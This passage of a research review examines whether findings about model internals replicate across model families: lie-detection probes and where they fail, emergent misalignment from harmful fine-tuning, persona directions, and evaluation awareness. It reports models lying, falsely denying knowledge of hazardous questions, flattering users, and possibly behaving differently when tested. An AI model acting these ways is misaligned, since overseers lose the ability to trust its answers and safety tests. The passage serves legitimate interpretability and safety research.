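Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of statements. They trained probes on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, and they repeated key parts of the work on two smaller Llama models and two Qwen2.5 models. They also built two datasets of lies:

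- In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.
- In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie.

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC on the two kinds of lie was only about 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, some useful for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. A probe trained on one dataset can therefore miss a general direction.

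Post-training seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models changed in a similar way.

The intervention evidence is much narrower, because Ying and colleagues steered only Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Most dataset-specific directions slightly strengthened this preference, while the general direction weakened it. The direction that best detects falsehoods across many settings may therefore play little role in how the model produces its answers.

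*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found the same contrast between models and datasets in lie probes trained on models from three laboratories (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Qwen2.5-72B). The probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie used for training and 0.67 on new types. A team that trained and tested probes on only one type of lie would have seen excellent results in all three models, and testing a fourth model would not have revealed the problem. A claim about lies in general should therefore be tested on several types of lie as well as several models.

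### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built such a sample, Liars' Bench. It contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest responses written by Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when under no pressure to lie, which separates lies from honest mistakes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained in the standard way did little better than chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

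In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it knows. On Llama's answers, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on Llama's middle layer and got 0.94, but at the 1 per cent threshold it still caught none of the 139 lies. A high AUROC means that lies tend to score higher than honest answers within the dataset, but an auditor needs a threshold that also works on other conversations.

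Even an AUROC of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because some random directions score nearly as high. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 of them on the same answers, and the best 2.5 per cent had an AUROC of at least 0.926. Nearly all the lies were versions of "I do not know", while most honest answers were not, so any direction that responds to this wording will do well. Flagging every denial of knowledge as a lie, without looking at the activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

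They therefore tried two directions that need no examples of lies. The **persona direction** is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. They compared it with probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. To get the **knowledge direction**, they gave the model the same scripted denial after questions it can answer and after questions nobody can answer. They tested it on lies and honest denials with the same or nearly the same wording.

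| Model | Persona direction: AUROC above or below single-dataset probes | Knowledge direction: AUROC | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.184 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | +0.094 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.175 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.106 | 0.602 | 0.584 |

Each direction succeeded in three of the four models. The refusal direction failed in Qwen and the truthfulness direction failed in Gemma, so these results don't show that one family is generally unlike the rest. The Gemma result is uncertain because it rests on only 34 lies.

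Poor role-play cannot fully explain why the persona direction did worse than the single-dataset probes in Qwen. Qwen at first stayed fully in character in only 28 per cent of its role-play answers, compared with 68 per cent or more for the other models. Al Zami and colleagues rewrote the instructions until Qwen did so in 69 per cent, but the persona direction still did worse. Most of the failure came from the dataset of false denials. When they left it out, the persona direction did slightly better than the probes in Qwen too.

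### Moving a deception probe from one family to another

Each probe and direction above was specific to one model. An auditor could save a lot of work by training a probe on an open-weight model and using it on others. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba, Phi-3-mini from Microsoft (3.8 billion weights) and SmolLM2-1.7B from Hugging Face. The models' coordinates differ, so Nyoma described every activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts, which puts the activations of all three models in a common format.

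The models answered 24 factual questions, once honestly and once in a role-play in which they were told to lie. A probe trained on one model was then tested on its ability to recognise another model's lies. Across the six combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with an average of 0.933. When the probe was trained on lies from the role-play and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average was 0.821, so it had learned more than the wording of one prompt.

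Prompts that ask for a lie were longer than those that ask for an honest answer, so a probe might have detected length rather than lying. Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Those transferred to or from Phi-3 stopped working or reversed their predictions, and the AUROC of the probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

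This does not prove that the original Phi-3 result was due to length. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, more than tripling the distance between its honest and deceptive activations relative to the other models. Nyoma could not determine which explanation was correct. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes length as ruled out, based on a test of a different deception measure in Qwen alone. After the length control, the only remaining evidence for transfer between families comes from one pair of small models.

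The transfer results also only show that deception can be read from a model's activations, not that it can be controlled through them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma added the deception direction while the model answered eight questions it could answer correctly, and the model never produced a plausible lie. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never made it answer truthfully.

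## Checking a finding across training recipes: emergent misalignment and personas

The studies of refusal and truthfulness mostly used chat models as their developers had released them. Researchers studying emergent misalignment have often trained models further themselves, changing one part of the recipe at a time. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions.

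Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the size of the effect depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions.

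Most later studies use similar scoring. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't count.

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the misaligned models converge on a common internal direction. Testing this requires varying the training data, the training method and the starting model, but each of the main tests has varied only one or two of these.

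### Fine-tunes of a single Qwen model

The claim comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo and colleagues. They used versions of one chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction as a difference between average activations.

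Nadaf reports that the cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in 44 of the model's 48 layers. Removing one version's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction from two other versions cut their misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, point out that all these transfers stayed within one chat model and its fine-tunes. This made the comparison easy, because fine-tunes of one model largely keep its coordinates. However, the study covered only one starting model, though it used several training datasets. The result is evidence about what training on harmful advice does to Qwen2.5-14B, but weak evidence about other models.

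For that one model, the agreement is well above chance. Nadaf measured how similar the three fine-tunes' activation shifts were in direction, after removing the shift common to fine-tuning in general. The score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters matched to the real ones.

Nadaf also found a possible reason for the agreement. He had the original chat model read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. He used the differences in activations to define a small "persona subspace" before any harmful training. When he removed this subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original chat model made up to 45.4 per cent of its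 answers misaligned.

If harmful fine-tuning strengthens something already in the chat model, models fine-tuned from it should resemble one another. But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so he could not tell whether he had removed misalignment or the ability to play a bad character at all.

### Persona features in GPT-4o and open-weight models

OpenAI researchers reached a similar explanation by another method. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for what had changed inside the model:

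1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and looked for those that caused misalignment while the answers stayed coherent.

This left ten features. The most effective, called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed misalignment.

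Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for incorrect answers. These experiments extend the behavioural finding to other training recipes. But the feature comes from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o, so nobody can directly look for the same feature in another company's model.

Researchers can, however, repeat the search, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained each model on harmful and on harmless answers about medicine, law and security, so that features that respond only to the topic would cancel out. In all four models, training on harmful answers strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features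 related to refusal, empathy and being an assistant.

This agreement is between descriptions of the features. The team read short explanations of the 200 features that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most, and sorted them by hand. Most were unrelated to alignment. From the rest, the team chose about 30 per model to test, favouring themes that earlier studies had reported. Choosing features this way makes it easier to find the expected themes in a new model than to discover that the model works differently.

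The steering results varied more. About a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Llama and Qwen had the fewest effective features. To test whether the effect was specific to the chosen features, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same 200. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. They did not report this comparison for Gemma 3 27B, where the effect was largest.

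### Changing the format of the training data

Soligo and colleagues' datasets cover different topics, but in all of them a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions still agree when the format changes. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on several datasets, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some conversations as code without changing the content. For example, a bad answer about blood donation became a function that returns that answer.

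| Model | Directions compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

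The high similarity among conversational datasets reproduces the original result in a second family, but it does not extend to code. The most informative comparison is between medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code, because it holds the content constant. The similarity of 0.46 suggests that format explains part of the difference, though the two directions still have a good deal in common.

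The difference also matters for interventions. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28 per cent. Anyone who used the insecure-code direction to repair this model, assuming both versions shared it, would have made the model worse. The comparison did not include removing a random direction, so the increase may not be specific to the insecure-code direction.

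Other studies suggest the same. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment carries over more easily to new topics than to new kinds of task. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web documents that strongly activated their persona features, such as stories about villains. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it did emerge reliably when they used questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can change the behaviour.

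Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. In a separate comparison of four models, they found no such relationship on average when they simply told the models to act evil, and concluded that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona.

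Olmo was an exception to that average, with nearly equal correlations for the evil prompt (−0.66) and emergent misalignment (−0.65). The argument against a general persona therefore depends on the other three models.

### How similar is similar?

Drake and Eberstadt question the similarity scores. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two unrelated directions can have a high cosine similarity because both have large components along the same few high-variance directions. To correct for this, they whitened the activation space, rescaling it so that ordinary variation was about equal in all directions.

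In Qwen2.5-32B, whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The medical and insecure-code directions were the most similar of the six pairs after whitening, at 0.27. For comparison, directions from models trained on the same insecure code with different seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. By this measure, two advice datasets can produce directions with little similarity, and the insecure-code direction is not an outlier.

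These figures do not simply overturn the others. Drake and Eberstadt obtained the code direction from a model trained with LoRA and the rest from models trained with full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights. The two measures also have different uses. Ablation works on the original activations, so the uncorrected similarity is relevant to whether removing one direction also removes much of another. The corrected score is better evidence of whether two directions share something specific to misalignment.

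The two teams' intervention results largely agree. Drake and Eberstadt took a version of Qwen trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction derived from that model, which reduced misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent. Removing a random direction or the insecure-code direction did not reduce them. In Olmo too, a direction from insecure code did not work in place of the medical model's own.

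The training method can even determine whether misalignment appears at all. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning on the same data. With bad medical advice, both methods made more than 20 per cent of answers misaligned. The rate also varied by chance between runs. In one of five LoRA runs on insecure code, it was only 0.12 per cent, the same as for a model trained on secure code. A team that had done only that run might have concluded that insecure code does not cause misalignment in this model.

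### Moving a direction between families

None of these comparisons shows whether a misaligned Qwen and a misaligned Gemma share a direction, because the two models' activations have different coordinates. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned one small model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Ministral 3), with 1 to 3 billion weights, on the same insecure code with nearly identical settings. Syed then computed a direction for each model by subtracting the original's average activations from those of the fine-tuned version.

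Syed counted "code spillover" rather than misalignment in the usual sense. Spillover means answers in which the model produced code or mentioned insecure programming patterns when it should not have. A model that answers a question about power with a Python function is behaving strangely but is not necessarily hostile. Spillover may not be specific to training on insecure code, since Drake and Eberstadt also saw models reply in code after training on secure code.

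The table shows how many of 115 answers contained spillover before and after Syed subtracted each model's own direction.

| Model | Before | After | Did random directions do much less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70 | 32 | Yes |
| Llama | 83 | 32 | Yes |
| Ministral | 55 | 17 | Yes |
| Gemma | 49 | 28 | In three of four random draws |

Within individual models, the directions passed this specificity control clearly in three families and less clearly in the fourth. They were useful for reducing the behaviour but mostly could not produce it. Adding the direction to the original model increased spillover only in Qwen, from 4 answers to 14.

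Syed then fitted a linear map between each pair of models and used it to transfer directions from one to the other. In 6 of the 12 combinations, subtracting the mapped direction reduced spillover, by 13 to 46 answers. The controls weaken the case for a mechanism common to several families, because in all six combinations at least one control direction of equal size did at least half as well. In Llama, random directions had little effect at the size of Llama's own direction but a large effect at the size of a mapped one. The mapped directions were therefore probably larger, and a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model. Syed also tested the maps on the same 115 prompts he used to fit them.

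He also ran a control, in Qwen only, by training on secure code. The resulting direction separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's no better than chance, whereas the direction from insecure code did so with 99.6 per cent accuracy. This control is worth repeating in the other families, because fine-tuning on any data normally changes a model's activations, and it is surprising that secure code left no detectable shift.

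### Shared attention heads

Similar directions could come from different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for the misalignment direction in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on the same three kinds of harmful advice that Soligo and colleagues used. They copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards that direction.

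Of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. Random lists would have shared about 0.001 heads on average. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent for the medical version, from 51 to 13 per cent for the financial one and from 42 to 11 per cent for the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

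The shared positions are less surprising than the calculation suggests, because all three fine-tunes inherited the same heads from one model. Haseeb and Tahir say their result does not show whether the heads recur with other architectures or training seeds.

### Which factor each study varied

The studies differ in what they varied, so they seem to contradict one another mainly when readers take them all as tests of the claim that emergently misaligned models share a direction.

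| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Topic of the advice | One Qwen2.5 model; advice format | Similar directions |
| Wang and colleagues | Topic of the training data | GPT-4o | Same persona feature active |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Topic of the advice | One Qwen2.5 model; advice format | Three shared heads |
| Li and colleagues | Topic and format | Starting model in each comparison | Similar directions for conversations, not for code |
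| Drake and Eberstadt | Dataset and training method | The Qwen2.5 family | Weak overlap after correction |
| Vetter and colleagues | Starting model and topic | Training settings | Similar kinds of feature, unequal effects |
| Syed | Starting model | Insecure-code dataset | A direction in each model, but no specific transfer |

The evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning one chat model on harmful advice about different topics produces models with similar misalignment directions. This holds in Qwen2.5 and Olmo by the usual measure of similarity. Testing more advice topics would do little to extend the claim, since researchers have already varied topic more than any other factor. The broader claim that all emergently misaligned models share a direction fails when the training data is insecure code, even when the models being compared started from the same model.

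An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model was trained on harmful data, let alone in what format. An auditor who uses a direction computed from harmful advice could therefore miss a model trained on insecure code.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to find directions for character traits without first making a model misaligned. To get a vector for evil, for example, researchers give the model one system prompt that calls for evil behaviour and another that calls for kindness, then subtract the average activations under the second from those under the first. Other vectors cover sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Researchers can use the vectors to monitor a model, steer it or detect how fine-tuning has changed its character.

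According to Nadaf's summary, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the vectors predicted behaviour mostly by distinguishing between types of prompt, and that the correlations were weaker within a single type. They also found that negative traits tended to change together, so a vector named after one trait may partly measure others.

Only the procedure generalises here, since researchers must compute a new vector for each model. Drake and Eberstadt used it to compute a persona vector in Qwen2.5-32B and compared that vector with a direction from their own misaligned models, finding a cosine similarity between 0.35 and 0.55. Adding the persona vector caused more misalignment than adding a random direction in the base model, the chat model and a version trained on secure code. But removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, while removing that model's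 own direction did, so this model's misalignment did not depend on the persona vector.

Intervening during training to prevent misalignment can increase it. Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the misalignment direction in two Qwen2.5 models during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Nadaf had prevented misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family by deleting a persona subspace. The two studies used different interventions and different training methods, so anyone claiming that "suppressing the persona prevents misalignment" has to specify both.

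### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and asked each model 240 questions in each role. For each role that a model played well enough, they averaged the model's activations. They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the roles differed. The first component is the direction along which the roles vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation.

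Components from different models have different coordinates, so the team compared the positions of the roles along them. For the first component, these positions had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. When a model answered in its default persona, its activations were close to the reviewer and consultant end.

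Agreement was weaker for later components. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma correlated with each of them at less than 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs. All three models had the same roles and questions, which may explain some of the agreement on the first component. It cannot explain all of it, because then the later components should have agreed as well.

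Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average across the other roles. In the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend using this subtraction rather than the first component to repeat the work in other models, because the first component may not be an Assistant Axis in every model. Their caution distinguishes two claims that the results from the three models can't separate: that a model has an axis running from its usual self to other characters, and that this axis is the main way its characters differ.

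Steering away from the Assistant end made all three models more likely to adopt another persona, but the type of persona differed. Qwen tended to adopt human personas, with details such as a birthplace and years of work experience. Gemma tended toward nonhuman characters, and Llama adopted both types equally often.

The team also limited how far a model could drift from its usual self. At selected layers, they replaced the activation h with

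h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest permitted position along it. If the activation is already above τ, nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula moves it up to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on the team's tests of ability. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, so the method carried over but its settings did not.

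Even if the three families count as independent, three successes in three give a lower bound on prevalence of only 37 per cent. The models also share several features that the study could not vary. All are dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token, and none ran as a reasoning model, because the team had switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Lu and colleagues say that none was a frontier model. They also say that repeating the work on reasoning models and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, would help show how commonly used products represent the Assistant.

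## Interpreting exceptions and failed replications: evaluation awareness and introspection

In the last two sections, several models lacked an effect that others had. For example, removing the refusal direction made Qwen3 14B refuse more often, and the persona direction was worse than ordinary probes at detecting lies in Qwen2.5-72B. What such a result means for a general claim depends on why the effect is missing. The reason can be hard to find, as shown by two disputes, over whether larger models distinguish tests from ordinary use more sharply and whether models other than Claude can detect a change to their own activations.

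### Four readings of a missing effect

| Reading | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| True counterexample | The claim covers the model, and the model lacks the property | The intervention demonstrably works in this model, the study is large enough, and the effect is absent at every reasonable setting |
| Test that failed to transfer | The model may have the property, but the procedure does not suit it | The effect appears once researchers choose the layer, strength or prompt afresh |
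| Too little power | The effect may be present but too weak or too rare for the study to detect | The confidence interval includes effects as large as the original one |
| Model outside the claim's scope | The claim never covered this model | The model fails a condition stated in the claim, according to a check that does not use the test result |

An easy way to look for a test that failed to transfer is to check whether the intervention has any effect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added directions to the activations of several open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a direction only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even on a neutral request such as "tell me something", so they kept adding it while the model wrote its answer. Without this check, they could have concluded that the model lacked the property when the intervention simply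 hadn't worked. The same reasoning applies to Gupta and colleagues' refusal study, in which only one of five models had a direction that passed the original quality check.

Adding prompts cannot make up for testing too few models, nor can it give enough power to a study that uses only two concepts or a single layer.

How much a failure should lower confidence depends on how often the test succeeds in models that do have the property. Call this rate s, and let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the property. If the test never gives false positives, the probability after a failure is

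p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a new model has a property, and the test for that property never succeeds on a model without it. If the test detects the property nine times in ten when it is present, a failed test lowers the probability to 29 per cent. If the test detects it only half the time, the probability is still 67 per cent after a failure. Researchers rarely know the detection rate for a new model, because they developed the test on an earlier one. They could estimate it by running the test on a few models known to have the property.

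### When narrowing a claim is legitimate

After a true counterexample, researchers can abandon a universal claim, allow for exceptions, or narrow the claim to a smaller population. Narrowing is often the right response.

Adding a condition to a claim after a failure merely protects the claim if the failure is the only evidence for the condition. "All models have the property except those with unusual internals" is empty if "unusual" means that the property is missing. Researchers should be able to check the condition without running the test for the property, and they should apply it to the models that support the claim as well as those that don't. They should also test the narrower claim on new models. If it passes, they have learned something from the exception about the cause of the effect.

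Dropping exceptions makes chance patterns look convincing. Suppose a team studies five model families and size has no real effect, so the measured signal is equally likely to rise or fall with size in each family. The signal will rise in all five about 3 per cent of the time. If the team may discard one family that does not fit, it can report a consistent rise about 19 per cent of the time.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

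Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only when tested, which would make safety tests less reliable. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that it grows with size according to a power law, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. A power law has the form

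signal = c × (number of weights)^k

where c and k are constants. If k were 0.1, for example, a model ten times as large would have a signal 26 per cent stronger. Chaudhary and colleagues proposed using the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

They measured the signal in three steps:

1. They ran each model on 203 artificial examples that contrast being tested with being deployed. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation for deployment from the average for testing, which gave one direction per layer.
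2. They ran the model on 400 prompts from another dataset, some typical of tests and some of ordinary use, and measured how far the activations lay along each direction.
3. They computed the AUROC for each layer and kept the layer where it was furthest from 0.5, in either direction.

The signal is the distance between that AUROC and 0.5. This distance cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must stop holding at some size.

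The paper's abstract refers to 15 models from four families, but the main analysis leaves out Qwen. The models listed for the other three families total ten.

| Family | Sizes (billions of weights) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 5 |
| Phi-3 | 3.6, 14 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 1 |

The figure of 15 probably includes the Qwen models. Only Gemma has more than two sizes, and GPT-OSS has one, so GPT-OSS cannot show a trend by itself. Much of the evidence for the law therefore comes from comparing models of different sizes from different developers, whose data and post-training also differ. These differences may affect evaluation awareness too. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness rose steadily during the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus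 4.5. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not their number, so size cannot explain that rise.

Chaudhary and colleagues give two reasons for excluding Qwen. The first is that its signal followed an "anomalous" pattern across layers, but that pattern is one of the test's results. They also report in their appendix that Qwen's signal did not grow with size, which would count against the law. The second reason is that Qwen may have seen benchmark data during training. The main evidence for this, described earlier, concerns mathematics problems rather than the prompts used here.

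They also applied the exclusion unevenly. They dropped Qwen2.5-32B, whose strongest signal was in layer 2, but kept Gemma 3 27B, whose strongest signal was in layer 3, unlike the rest of its family. They noted this resemblance between the two models. The result for the only GPT-OSS model is also uncertain, because its signal was substantially weaker when they used either of two other chat templates, which are formats for marking who is speaking in a conversation.

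### Eleven models with more sizes per family

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. He also asked each model whether each of the 400 prompts was more likely to come from an evaluation or from real deployment. Half the prompts came from each source, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

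| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
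| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

In Qwen, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers as model size increases, and its rank correlation with size is about −0.1. In Gemma 2, it falls with each increase in size. The smallest Llama has the highest AUROC of all the models.

With 400 prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024. The drop from Qwen 3B to 7B is therefore about three standard errors, and the drop from the smallest Gemma to the largest is more than four. Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either drop. But there is only one training run of each size, so a low score may be peculiar to that run. The order of the three Gemma scores is weak evidence of a downward trend, because three unrelated scores would decrease with model size one time in six by chance.

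Manek ran two checks for contamination on the same prompts. He first gave each model the opening 60 per cent of each of 50 prompts and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.16 across all 11 models, where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen's were similar to the others. He then compared the probability each model assigned to the text of 100 test prompts and 100 similar prompts from the same benchmark. Memorised text should receive an unusually high probability, but every model assigned a lower probability to the test prompts than to the similar ones.

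The probability check is the weaker of the two, because the comparison prompts may have been easier to predict and some of them shared text with the test prompts. Neither check rules out that the models learned from general writing about AI evaluation. But together they provide no support for excluding Qwen on the grounds that it had memorised this dataset.

This was not an exact replication. Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues had used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and his largest model had 32 billion weights rather than 70 billion. His results for Gemma 2 therefore do not contradict a rise within Gemma 3. The two studies also scored layers slightly differently. Chaudhary and colleagues gave full credit to a layer whose direction ranked the prompts backwards, while Manek recorded the highest AUROC, which would miss such a layer. Both studies used the test prompts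 to choose each model's best layer. This inflates every score, and may inflate larger models' scores slightly more because they have more layers to choose from.

The two studies largely agree on Qwen2.5. Neither found that the signal grew steadily with size, and both found that the 32-billion-parameter model's signal was strongest in layer 2 of 64. Since different researchers obtained these results, Qwen is probably a true counterexample to a law meant to hold across families. Chaudhary and colleagues could still defend a law limited to uncontaminated models, but they would need evidence that Qwen is contaminated in the relevant way, and they would need to test the law on new families with several sizes each.

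The test may also be part of the problem, because the direction comes from artificial examples and may not capture everything a model represents about being tested. A faulty direction can't fully explain the Gemma 2 result, because accuracy when asked directly fell along with the AUROC. In Qwen, accuracy and AUROC don't rise together. The three larger models answered correctly 59 to 62 per cent of the time and the three smaller ones 48 to 56 per cent, but the smaller ones include the two with the highest AUROC. So in Qwen, a claim that evaluation awareness grows with size would fail for probes but might have some support for answers to a direct question. Manek used only one wording of that question, so another could give a different result.

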